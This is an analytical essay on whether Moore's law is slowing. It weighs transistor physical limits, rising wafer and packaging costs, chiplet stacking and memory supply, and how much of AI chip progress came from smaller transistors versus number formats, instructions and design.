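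The 2015 edition of the old roadmap gave an economic reason instead, predicting that by 2021 manufacturers would no longer find it worthwhile to shrink transistors, though they could still raise density by layering them, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). The prediction was wrong about logic as a whole, since the later N3 and N2 nodes both made cells smaller. It was nearly right about gate pitch, which was 51 nanometres at TSMC's N5 and is 48 at N2, by imec's figure.

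This history is a good reason to distrust predictions that progress must stop in a particular year, but it is weaker evidence that the old pace will return. Some predicted limits did hold. Voltage stopped falling around 2005, and nobody has found a way to restart Dennard scaling. The workarounds also added manufacturing steps and cost, so density kept rising but transistors did not stay cheap.

### Physical floors

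Atoms are still small compared with most parts of a transistor. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nanometres, so a gate pitch of 42 nanometres spans about 77 repeats. The tightest constraint is the thickness of the channel. As the channel gets shorter, it must also get thinner, or current leaks through the part furthest from the gate. The A2 node calls for channels less than 10 nanometres long. According to imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, silicon thin enough for such channels is much worse at carrying current.

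Electrons can also tunnel straight through a short channel that is supposed to be off. In the simplest textbook model, the chance of this is about

e^(−2κL)

where L is the length of the barrier and κ depends on its height and on how heavy the electron behaves in the material. For a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an electron with a fifth of its normal mass, 2κ is about 2.5 per nanometre. Each nanometre removed then multiplies tunnelling by 12, and going from 10 nanometres to 5 multiplies it by almost 300,000. No improvement in lithography changes this.

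imec's answer for A2 is to replace silicon with materials such as tungsten disulfide, which conduct well in sheets a few atoms thick. In 2026 it presented n-type and p-type transistors of this kind made with EUV at a pitch of 50 nanometres, slightly looser than the gates at N2. On imec's schedule, then, silicon's thickness and tunnelling become the main obstacles around 2041. Contacts, wires and cost are the constraints before that.

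The minimum energy per operation is harder to determine. Katti and colleagues put it at around 100 femtojoules for conventional chips (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). They list the H100 at 5.65 trillion operations per second per watt, or 177 femtojoules per operation, which would leave room for less than a twofold gain in efficiency.

That can't be a firm limit, because the paper's table includes an Intel research chip at 67 femtojoules per operation. TSMC's claimed savings of 30 percent per step would take the H100's design to 87 femtojoules at N2, if the rest of the chip improved as much as the logic. The result also depends on what counts as an operation, since multiplying 4-bit numbers takes far less energy than multiplying 16-bit ones.

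Thermodynamics sets a much lower floor. Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 0.000003 femtojoules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Katti and colleagues' figure is about 35 million times higher. Ordinary circuits can't get near the thermodynamic limit because one operation switches many transistors, each with enough energy to be distinguishable from random noise, and charges the wires between them. Energy efficiency can probably still improve by more than a factor of two, but an improvement by a factor of millions is unlikely.

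### Paying for the next steps

Each step along the roadmap also takes more work than the last. Nicholas Bloom and other economists documented in 2020 that the research effort needed to keep up the doubling had grown. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) describes an odd combination of record demand for chips and massive research efforts that bring small gains.

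Bajarin estimates that the capital cost of a wafer rose 75 to 88 percent in the five years from N5 to N2, or 12 to 13 percent a year. On imec's roadmap, logic density rises about 9 percent a year over the eight years from A10 to A3. If the capital cost of a wafer kept growing at its recent rate, the capital cost of each transistor would rise by 25 to 40 percent over those eight years, even if every node arrived on time.

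AI revenue can probably pay for the steps up to about 2030. High-performance computing already brings in two-thirds of TSMC's sales, and TSMC wouldn't have committed to High-NA in September if it expected that demand to disappear. CFET is a riskier investment. Imec says chipmakers are reluctant to switch to a new type of transistor because they have to buy new tools, and that they want a design that will last several nodes. To justify the switch, chipmakers will need to believe around 2030 that customers will still pay for A5 and A3 in the second half of the 2030s. If AI spending has fallen by the time they decide, the cheaper choice is to keep refining gate-all-around transistors, which would forgo most of the density gain that imec plans after A10.

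## Larger packages and stacked dies as a substitute for smaller transistors

Chipmakers can also add transistors to a processor without shrinking them, by putting more silicon in its package. TSMC expects the number of compute transistors in its largest packages to rise up to 48-fold between 2024 and 2029 (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview*). At that rate, the count would double about every eleven months, while the density of the densest logic takes several years to double. Most of the growth would come from adding dies.

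### Why AI dies stopped growing

A lithography machine prints the pattern on its mask onto the wafer at a quarter of its length and width. The pattern can measure at most 104 by 132 millimetres, so, as SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* explains, the largest printed field is 26 by 33 millimetres. This area of 858 square millimetres is the reticle limit.

Nvidia's largest dies have filled nearly all of this field since 2017. Wires inside a die are finer than any connection between dies and carry each bit faster and with less energy, so designers have good reason to fill the field before paying for a second die.

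High-NA machines tighten the limit. *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that their optics shrink the mask pattern eightfold in one direction, which halves the field to 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres. To make a die as large as the H100's, a factory would have to print each High-NA layer in two halves and stitch them together. ASML (2026), which builds the machines, says Intel already offers customers design kits for stitching. Intel and ASML claim that stitching carries no penalty, but SemiAnalysis doubts that every chip designer will accept a stitched die and expects special design rules near the seam.

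### Side by side, stacked, or a whole wafer

Chipmakers usually get past the limit by mounting several dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". The interposer also connects the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM dies. In Nvidia's B200, small silicon bridges make the finest connections.

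TSMC now makes CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles, meaning 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die. It plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks, and a larger one for 2029. Intel says packages made with its competing EMIB-T method will exceed 12 reticles by 2028. These sizes include the area under the memory, so a 14-reticle package holds less than 14 reticles of processor silicon.

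Manufacturers can also stack the dies. In hybrid bonding, the factory polishes two pieces of silicon very flat and presses them together so that the copper pads on their faces fuse without solder. TSMC has reduced the distance between pads from 9 micrometres in 2023 to 6 in 2025 and plans 4.5 by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). AMD's MI300 combines both methods by stacking compute dies on top of other dies and placing the finished stacks beside the memory in a CoWoS package.

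The number of connections per square millimetre is inversely proportional to the square of the pitch. A 6-micrometre pitch allows about 27,800, and a 4.5-micrometre pitch allows about 49,400, or 1.8 times as many. Nenni reports that TSMC's stacking offers up to 56 times the connection density of side-by-side packaging, which matches the ratio of densities at pitches of 6 and 45 micrometres. But SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC's bridges can connect at 24 micrometres, and stacking at 6 micrometres is only 16 times as dense as that.

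The first three rows below show how much bandwidth each method can support. Their figures come from UCIe, an industry standard for links between chiplets, as reported by Converge Digest.

| Method | Connection pitch | Peak bandwidth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, ordinary package | 100–130 µm | 0.224 TB/s per mm of edge | – |
| Side by side, interposer or bridges | 25–55 µm | 1.3 TB/s per mm of edge | 5.5 reticles now, 14 in 2028 |
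| Hybrid bonding | under 1 to 9 µm | 300 TB/s per mm² of area | up to one reticle per layer |
| Whole wafer | ordinary on-chip wires | not covered by UCIe | up to about 52 reticles |

Two dies that share a 33-millimetre edge on an interposer could therefore exchange up to 43 terabytes per second. Stacked dies connect across their whole area. The figure of 300 presumably applies to the finest pitches, which are much finer than TSMC's. If it holds at 1 micrometre and bandwidth is proportional to the number of connections, bonds at a 6-micrometre pitch would carry about 8 terabytes per second through each square millimetre. A bonded area of 800 square millimetres would then carry more than 150 times as much as the shared edge.

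Stacking also saves energy because the wires are shorter. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, so charging it to 0.75 volts takes about 0.11 picojoules per millimetre. Charging a 20-millimetre wire across a die takes about 2.2 picojoules, while charging a 0.05-millimetre wire to the layer above takes less than 0.01. The circuits at each end also use energy, and TSMC claims only a fivefold gain in efficiency, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

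That gain applies to the connections between dies, not to the arithmetic. If the dies in a 2,000-watt package exchange 10 terabytes per second at one picojoule per bit, the link uses 80 watts. A fivefold improvement in energy per bit would save 64 watts, about 3 percent of the package's power.

Cerebras goes furthest, making one processor from a whole wafer and running wires across the gaps where the wafer would normally be cut into chips. The largest square that fits on a 300-millimetre wafer covers 45,000 square millimetres, or about 52 reticles. At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, it would contain about 45 flaws, so a flawless one would practically never occur. Cerebras therefore divides the wafer into hundreds of thousands of small cores, includes spares and routes data around the broken ones.

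TSMC's planned SoW-X technology would instead assemble separate dies at wafer scale, covering up to 40 reticles and including 64 memory stacks. TSMC now expects it in 2029, two years later than in the plan Wccftech described. A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of 82 reticles, so package area can double fewer than four times from today's 5.5 reticles as long as factories build packages on such wafers. SoW-X would account for nearly three of those doublings.

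### What smaller dies save

Dividing a processor into smaller dies can also reduce how much silicon a factory throws away. At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, the usual yield formula gives a working share of 45 percent for 800-square-millimetre dies and 82 percent for 200-square-millimetre dies. To get 800 square millimetres of working silicon, the factory must process about 1,780 square millimetres of wafer with the large dies and 980 with the small ones.

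The manufacturer has to test the small dies before joining them, though, because the probability that four untested dies all work is 0.82⁴, or 45 percent, the same as for one large die.

Epoch AI estimates that a wafer for the B200 costs $17,000, or 24 cents per square millimetre. Ignoring losses at the wafer's edge, the chip's two 800-square-millimetre dies would then cost $856 at a 45 percent yield. Eight dies of 200 square millimetres would cost $470. If each of these needed 10 percent more area for its links to the others (an assumed figure), the eight would cost $527, still $329 less than the two large dies.

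Even that estimate of the saving is probably too high, because makers can switch off the broken parts of a large die, and Epoch considers a 60 percent yield most likely. At that yield, the two large dies cost $641, and using eight small ones instead saves only $114.

Assembly puts the rest of the saving at risk, because a package that fails its final test wastes its dies and memory. The B200's memory costs $2,900, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The eight-die design has six more dies to attach than the two-die design. If each extra die had a 1.5 percent chance of ruining the package, the losses would cancel the $329 saving. A 0.5 percent chance would be enough to cancel the $114 saving. Nvidia therefore has good reason to use a few very large dies.

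Assembly yields have apparently improved a great deal. Epoch assumed that between 65 and 95 percent of B200 packages worked and estimated the resulting loss at about $1,000 per chip. In August 2026, Jun He, who runs TSMC's packaging business, said yields for 5.5-reticle packages consistently exceeded 98 percent, according to TrendForce. With $3,800 of dies and memory in each package, a 98 percent yield cuts the loss to about $78. The higher yield lowers the cost per processor transistor, but TSMC can't repeat the gain because so few packages now fail.

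### More transistors at the same price

In its annual report for 2024, TSMC claimed that its stacking technology "extends Moore's Law through system-level scaling" and brings cost benefits. The claim about Moore's law is true if one counts transistors per package, but the 48-fold forecast depends mainly on adding silicon. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* attributes it to a fourfold rise in density and an increase from 2 to 24 compute chiplets. A 14-reticle package has room for only about ten large dies, so the 24 chiplets are presumably smaller or stacked.

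The fourfold rise in density is also hard to reconcile with TSMC's other claims. Its stated density gains from N5 to N3E, N2 and A14 multiply to about 2.2. With twelve times as many chiplets, that would give a 26-fold increase in transistors, little more than half the advertised increase.

A second identical die doesn't make transistors cheaper or more efficient, and joining the dies adds to the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the B200's processor dies cost $900 and its packaging costs $1,100, not counting assembly losses. Some of that packaging connects memory, so the second die accounts for only part of the packaging cost. Across AI chips, Epoch AI estimated that packaging made up 15 percent of component costs in late 2025 and processor dies made up 13 percent.

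Packaging can still lower costs when designers use an older node for circuits that hardly shrink, as AMD does with its stacked caches. If memory and external connections take up 400 square millimetres of a chip, that area costs about $170 on N2 and $91 on N5 at the rumoured wafer prices, before yield losses. Moving it to an N5 die saves about $79, less the cost of joining the two dies.

Larger packages also save buyers some of the cost of connecting separate processors, and data moves faster inside a package than between packages. For training large models, these advantages may matter more than a lower cost per transistor.

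### Footprint density

Footprint density is the total number of transistors in all layers of a stacked chip divided by the area the chip covers, in square millimetres. If two layers each have 150 million transistors per square millimetre, the footprint density is 300 million. The density of each layer is still 150 million, and the manufacturer pays for twice as much silicon.

Comparing that 300 million with the density of a single layer of N2 would make the older process look denser than the newer one, but N2 could also be stacked, and two layers at the estimated 236 million would reach 472 million. A fair comparison uses the same number of layers for both processes, or divides the number of transistors by the total area of silicon in the stack. This matters for stacked chips such as Huawei's, whose makers quote a single large density figure.

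The distinction between stacking dies and shrinking transistors is less clear for CFETs, which stack transistors within a single die. The monolithic version needs only one wafer of transistors, while bonding two dies requires two processed wafers. Its higher density could therefore lower the cost per transistor if the extra steps were cheap enough.

### Heat and bending

Stacking dies concentrates heat as well as transistors. The H100 gives off an average of about 0.86 watts per square millimetre, so two such layers would give off about 1.7 watts per square millimetre of footprint, and heat from the lower layer would have to pass through the upper one.

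In simulations at imec, placing memory directly on top of a graphics processor raised the processor's peak temperature to 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C when the memory sat beside it, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025). In the simulated design, four stacks of twelve memory dies each sat between the processor and the cooler. The researchers lowered the peak to 70.8°C by merging memory stacks, improving heat flow through the silicon, cooling the package from both sides and halving the processor's clock speed.

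The lower clock speed made training steps 28 percent slower. imec's James Myers said the package would still outperform the side-by-side design because of its higher throughput density, or performance per unit of package area. Like footprint density, this measure favours stacking, because four processors would fit in a package that now holds one or two. It does not measure performance per dollar or per watt. imec has only simulated the design.

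Chip designers have been cautious about stacking too. Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom and Fujitsu avoid stacking logic on logic in Monaka, a server processor planned for 2027, partly because of heat. They also use a 9-micrometre pitch, although TSMC offers 6. TSMC once planned to reach 4.5 micrometres in 2026 and 3 in 2027, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's 3D Stacked SoIC Packaging Making Quick Progress*. It now expects to reach 4.5 in 2029. The French research organisation CEA has bonded dies to wafers at a pitch of 1 micrometre, so the delay doesn't reflect a physical limit. TSMC may see little reason to hurry because so few customers use even the current pitch.

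Packages that spread sideways warp because the board under the dies expands by roughly 15 millionths of its length per degree, while silicon expands by about 3 millionths. As a 100-millimetre package cools by 200 degrees after soldering, the board shrinks about a quarter of a millimetre more than the silicon, which is several times the spacing of the connections on an interposer. The strain can break contacts under the dies.

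Warping may already have prevented Nvidia's next doubling of compute dies per package. In March 2026 the company showed Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory (Shilov, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*). By June it had reportedly dropped that design for one with two dies because of "manufacturing execution concerns" (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). Schilling (2026), in *Probleme beim Packaging*, presumes that warping was the cause, though Nvidia had not commented.

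If Rubin Ultra's dies have as many transistors as Rubin's, the change from four dies to two lengthens the doubling time for transistors per Nvidia package from 1.9 years to 2.7 years, measured from 2020 to 2027. The four-die design would have been slightly ahead of Moore's pace. Nvidia can still put more packages in each rack, but connections between packages are longer and slower than those inside one.

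### Packaging and memory supply in 2026

In 2025, packaging and memory were scarcer than processor wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Adding a die to each package was therefore difficult even when TSMC could make the die.

Epoch estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives an estimate of over 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) relays figures of 130,000 and 200,000 for the same years.

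These are wafers, and larger packages use them up faster. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for 15 packages of 5.5 reticles, but fewer than six of 14 reticles. If every package grew that much, TSMC would need about two and a half times the capacity to make the same number. Larger packages also take longer to test. Blackwell, the B200's generation, reportedly needs three to four times as much testing time as the H100's, and Rubin could need up to seven times as much.

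He said in August that TSMC was "getting very close" to meeting demand for CoWoS. The reports of a price increase of up to 20 percent, which TSMC has not confirmed, came two months later. Both could be true, since a customer may be able to get enough packages and still pay more for them. At Epoch's estimate of $1,100 for packaging a B200, a 20 percent increase would add $220 per chip.

Memory may now be harder to get. He named memory and the layered boards that form the base of each package as bottlenecks, and expected both to be in short supply for the next few years. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM, and the next generation could take nearly four times as much, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). Memory rose from 52 percent of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent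 in late 2025, by Epoch's estimate, so a package with more memory stacks is especially exposed to the shortage.

Processor wafers are also running short. SemiAnalysis forecast that demand for TSMC's N3 would exceed capacity in the second half of 2026, The Decoder reports, and that AI chips would take 86 percent of N3 output in 2027, up from just under 60 percent in 2026. A denser node fits more transistors on each wafer, but a larger package needs more wafers, some of which now have to come from other products. SemiAnalysis calculated that reallocating a quarter of smartphone N3 wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin processors.

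## How much AI chip progress came from smaller transistors

Most of the growth in AI chip speed came before the recent move to packages with several large processor dies. Nvidia rates its best chip of 2022 at about a thousand times as many operations per second as its best chip of 2012. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, credits smaller transistors with a factor of only 2.5. That is probably too low, because several of the design changes he credits with the rest needed far more transistors than a die could hold in 2012. Even so, smaller transistors contributed less than better design did.

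### Dally's thousandfold gain

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) compared the K20X of 2012, rated at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, rated at 4,000 trillion, or 1,015 times as many. He split the gain into four factors, which multiply to exactly 1,000. The last column below gives every doubling equal weight, whichever factor it comes from.

| Source | Factor | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
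|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Smaller transistors (28nm to 5nm) | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |

Dally told the conference that "by and large, the biggest gain we got was from better number representation" (StatNano, 2023). The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers, while the H100's rating is for 8-bit ones. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 therefore shrinks it about 16-fold, and energy falls by a similar amount. By Dally's figures for a 45nm process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes 4.6 picojoules, while an 8-bit multiplication followed by a 32-bit integer addition takes 0.3.

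Complex instructions help because each one does more work. Fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5, so the overhead is 2,000 percent. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices at a time, which takes 64 multiply-adds. Dally puts the overhead at 22 percent for this instruction and 16 percent for the 8-bit version.

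Sparsity, which Nvidia introduced with the A100, speeds up calculations by skipping zeros. It works only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave it out of their main results because its benefit depends on the data. Without sparsity, Dally's thousandfold gain is 500-fold.

The 2023 list has no separate entry for die size, power or price. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which is rated at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. Dally raised the factor for number formats to 32 and the factor for smaller transistors to 3, and added a factor of 2 for die size because the B200 has two dies. The factors in his updated list multiply to 4,800. He put the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, which implies that power quadrupled. He was still using the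 5,000-fold figure in 2026, according to a summary of his Singapore lecture in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of Nvidia's fastest chips rose 22.7 percent a year, or nearly 12-fold in twelve years. Adjusted for that increase, a 5,000-fold gain in speed is about a 430-fold gain in speed per dollar.

### Comparing chips in the same number format

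Dally doesn't define the factor of 2.5 in his slides. In his list of possible future gains, he describes better manufacturing as "capacitance scaling", which suggests he meant energy per operation, not the number of transistors. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), a study that used software to design an AI chip for several nodes, also found a modest energy gain. Its 3nm design was 48 times as fast as its 28nm design but used nearly 14 times as much power, so its performance per watt was only 3.5 times as high. The software chose a different design at each node, so the process alone doesn't explain the difference.

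Smaller transistors appear to have played a larger role when judged by transistor counts. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100 of 2017 on a die of the same size, so density rose more in those five years than the 2.5-fold gain Dally estimates for the whole decade. The table compares rated speeds in the same number format, with sparsity on for both chips or off for both.

| Step | Format | Gain in speed | Gain in transistors | Gain in speed per transistor |
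|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) to V100 (2017) | 16-bit | 5.9 × | 1.4 × | 4.3 × |
| V100 to H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 8 × | 3.8 × | 2.1 × |
| H100 to B200 (2024) | 8-bit | 2.5 × | 2.6 × | 1.0 × |
| B200 to Rubin (2026) | 4-bit | 5 × | 1.6 × | 3.1 × |

The step from the P100 to the V100 is the best evidence that design improvements made AI chips faster. Transistor density hardly changed, but speed rose almost sixfold, mostly because of Tensor Cores. From the V100 to the H100, the extra transistors account for nearly two-thirds of the speed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The B200 is no faster per transistor than the H100 at 8 bits. Its gain came from a second die and the new 4-bit format.

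Design again contributed more with Nvidia's Rubin chip, if SemiAnalysis is right that it performs 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Nvidia moved the chip's external connections to separate small dies, which freed space on the main dies for arithmetic.

From the P100 to the B200, speed in the same number format rose about 118-fold. Higher transistor density contributed a factor of about 4.8, more silicon a factor of about 2.8, and higher speed per transistor the remaining 8.7. On a logarithmic scale, smaller transistors accounted for about a third of the gain, compared with 13 percent in Dally's 2023 list. Their true share may be somewhat higher, since part of the gain in speed per transistor came from transistors that switch faster or use less energy. Including the gains from changes in number format, which this comparison leaves out, would lower the share.

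### Rated speed and useful speed

Del Sozzo and colleagues don't separate design from manufacturing, but their trends help check the size of Dally's total. For the fastest Nvidia chip of each year, speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 68.7 percent a year, or 187-fold in ten years. Doubling that once for 8-bit numbers and once for sparsity gives about 750, so a thousandfold gain in rated speed is plausible. The 187-fold gain already includes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, because chips made before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware and the researchers used their 32-bit speeds instead.

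Memory bandwidth grew much more slowly, doubling every 3.4 years, or less than eightfold in a decade. Programs that spend much of their time waiting for data therefore gained far less than the ratings suggest. *Exstill* (2026) describes a language model with eight billion parameters that takes 3.85 milliseconds to produce one token, which is a word or part of one. About 2.8 milliseconds of that goes to work that grows with the model's size, much of it moving the parameters from memory. A new node doesn't speed this up much, because on-chip memory has nearly stopped shrinking and reaching external memory over an ordinary connection takes as much energy as before. Stacked memory beside the processor did help, but that gain came from packaging rather than smaller transistors.

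Davies and Sankaralingam, in *Defying Moore*, used a model to estimate how much of the benefit of a new node reaches real AI programs. They divide a program's running time into a share b limited by memory bandwidth, a share c limited by arithmetic and a share l limited by delays. If a new node speeds these up by factors of s_b, s_c and s_l, the whole program speeds up by

1 / (b/s_b + c/s_c + l/s_l)

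For a large language model, they take c = 0.64 and l = 0.10, which leaves b = 0.26. They compare a 12nm chip with a 3nm chip of the same size, about 800 square millimetres:

- Arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold, because the chip has room for 6.7 times as many units and each runs 2.165 times as fast.
- Work limited by delays speeds up 2.6-fold, if it improves with the square root of the extra room.
- Work limited by memory bandwidth doesn't speed up at all, because designers can attach the same memory to either chip.

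The overall speedup is 1 / (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039), or 2.9-fold, whereas three generations of doubling would give 8-fold. From 7nm to 3nm, the speedup is only 1.45-fold. Most of the remaining time is spent on memory, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the 2.9-fold speedup only to 3.3-fold.

The paper calls a 2.9-fold gain a best case, which is slightly too strong. It reports shares of 72 percent for arithmetic, 3 percent for delays and 25 percent for bandwidth when the V100, itself a 12nm chip, ran BERT, an early language model. With those shares, the formula gives a 3.2-fold gain. The 2.9 figure also isn't a forecast for complete products, because new chips usually come with faster memory too. Doubling the bandwidth would raise it to 4.7. The model still supports the narrower claim that smaller transistors help AI programs much less than transistor counts imply.

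Davies and Sankaralingam asked whether a better design could make up for an older node. They simulated a 12nm chip with simple cores, wide arithmetic units and small processors that send data to the cores before the cores request it. A version of 498 square millimetres was 2.5 times as fast as the 7nm A100 at running models and 2.2 times as fast at training them. A version at the reticle limit was only 1.4 times as fast as the 5nm H100 at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them, and it was slower at training BERT. Nobody has built either simulated chip, and the H100 benefits from years of software tuning. The smaller lead over the H100 is also evidence that manufacturing matters. Davies and Sankaralingam concede that raw computing power becomes harder to match by design as transistors become more plentiful.

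### Why the factors can't be separated

The contributions of number formats, instructions and transistors depend on one another. Dally's energy figures show this for number formats and instructions. The table gives the energy per multiply-add, assuming 30 picojoules of overhead for every instruction.

| Format | One multiply-add per instruction | 64 multiply-adds per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 34.6 pJ | 5.1 pJ |
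| 8-bit | 30.3 pJ | 0.8 pJ |

Switching to 8-bit numbers alone saves only 12 percent because the overhead dominates, but the same switch saves a factor of 6.6 once the matrix instructions are in place. Together, the two changes save a factor of 45, which can't be correctly divided between them because the effect of one depends on the other.

Smaller transistors also mattered, because a chip needs 64 multipliers instead of one to do 64 multiply-adds at once. At the P100's density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 3,200 square millimetres, nearly four times the reticle limit, so Nvidia could not have made such a chip on one die in 2016. But four times as many transistors arranged as in the P100 would have given only about four times the speed.

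*DeepScaleTool* (2021), which models how circuits change between process nodes, found that transistor area kept shrinking at the traditional rate or faster, but delays improved little at recent nodes. This suggests that a new node mostly lets designers fit more transistors in the same area, and that how much faster the chip gets depends on how they use them.

### Which gains can engineers repeat?

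Using fewer bits per number can add little more speed. Nvidia has already halved the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4, and only two halvings remain before a number is a single bit. If each doubled the speed, the total gain would be fourfold, and most models would probably lose accuracy long before that. Del Sozzo and colleagues call further cuts implausible as a source of steady progress. They estimate that Huang's law, which relies on such cuts, gives a rate of progress nearly twice the true one.

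Better formats can still make 4-bit numbers more useful. With 4-bit whole numbers, a value of 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33 percent. Dally showed that spacing the representable values logarithmically cuts the worst error to 9 percent. Nvidia has also tested giving each small group of numbers its own scale, and a 5nm test chip that did this performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. Part of that tenfold advantage came from running the test chip at 0.46 volts, which makes it slow.

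Complex instructions can bring little further gain. The overhead is 16 to 22 percent, so removing all of it would make the arithmetic at most about 1.2 times as efficient. Sparsity could in principle bring more, since a chip that needed only one non-zero value in every four could double its rated speed again, but it is hard to find models that stay accurate with so many zeros.

Nvidia has also gained speed by taking chip space from functions that AI doesn't need, which it can do only once for each function. Its B300 runs 4-bit arithmetic 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, when the usual ratio is two. At the same time, Nvidia cut back the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use, which had peaked with the H100.

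Fuchs and Wentzlaff made the general case for such limits in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019). They argued that much of the benefit of specialised chips depends on having more transistors, and that returns diminish once a design fits its task well. Davies and Sankaralingam object that the study doesn't treat deep learning in detail. Still, the exhausted gains from cutting instruction overhead are an example of the diminishing returns that Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted.

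Specialisation can also go too far when programs keep changing. In *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, Lu (2026) assumes that a share S of the work has to stay on programmable hardware because its users keep finding better ways to use extra computing power. In his model, giving space to specialised hardware is worthwhile only if that hardware is more than 1/(1 − S) times as efficient as the programmable part, or more than ten times if S is 0.9. Lu's assumption is debatable because Tensor Cores sped up the kind of work whose value keeps growing. Lu would answer that matrix multiplication is so widely used in AI that hardware for it now counts as programmable.

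Dally expects the gains to continue, according to Merritt's Nvidia blog post *Heeding Huang's Law*. But in 2024 he forecast another tenfold rise in hardware efficiency, from sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement, which is much smaller than the past gain of 1,250-fold in twelve years. That gain amounts to a doubling every 14 months, and at that pace engineers would use up a tenfold gain in less than four years. The product executive Steve Roddy had warned in 2020 that Huang's law could run out within a decade, according to The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*.

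### The case for more room in design and software

Charles Leiserson and colleagues were more hopeful in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020). They expected further gains to come from the "top", meaning software, algorithms and chip design, as opposed to the transistors at the bottom. For decades programmers could leave software inefficient because the next chip would run it faster, so there is a lot of inefficiency left to remove. But they expected these gains to be uneven and sporadic, and to diminish as people explored each problem more fully.

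Better software can speed up AI training without new chips. Dally reported that it made A100 chips up to 2.5 times as fast at training in two and a half years, the same factor he attributed to smaller transistors over a decade. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to match an early image-recognition model halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. These results don't show how long such gains can continue.

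Engineers can also save a lot of energy by moving less data. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from separate memory chips takes 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit. Rearranging a program to fetch each number less often can therefore save more energy than improving the multiplier. Doing this well takes the kind of co-design that Huang credits for Nvidia's gains. Lu divides efficiency into silicon, number formats, architecture and systems, but warns that the division is only a rough guide because the four interact strongly.

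Sankaralingam, now at Nvidia Research, argues in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) that engineers have barely explored the possible chip designs. He estimates that a company seriously considers only 50 to 100 structurally different designs per chip generation. His best example of a missed opportunity is that chipmakers kept selling one design for both stages of running a language model, even though using different hardware for each could raise throughput by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. Arithmetic limits how fast a model can process the prompt, while memory limits how fast it can generate the answer.

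Sankaralingam wants AI systems to search for such ideas. In 165 trials, language models received a published design problem without its solution, and he judged 95 percent of their answers viable. But a viable idea still has to be turned into a faster chip, and we can infer little about how good the best untried designs are from how many there are. His own example is worth about one doubling, and a company can split the two tasks only once.

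## What a slowdown does to projections of AI compute

AI developers can get more computing by spending more on chips or by getting more from each dollar, and Moore's law affects only the second. While spending doubles every year, cutting the annual gain in computing per dollar from 35 percent to 15 percent lowers yearly growth in total computing only from 2.7-fold to 2.3-fold. If spending stops growing, the same cut more than doubles the time needed for a tenfold increase in computing.

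### Spending and price-performance

The computing power bought in a year equals the money spent on chips times what each dollar buys, so the growth rates multiply:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

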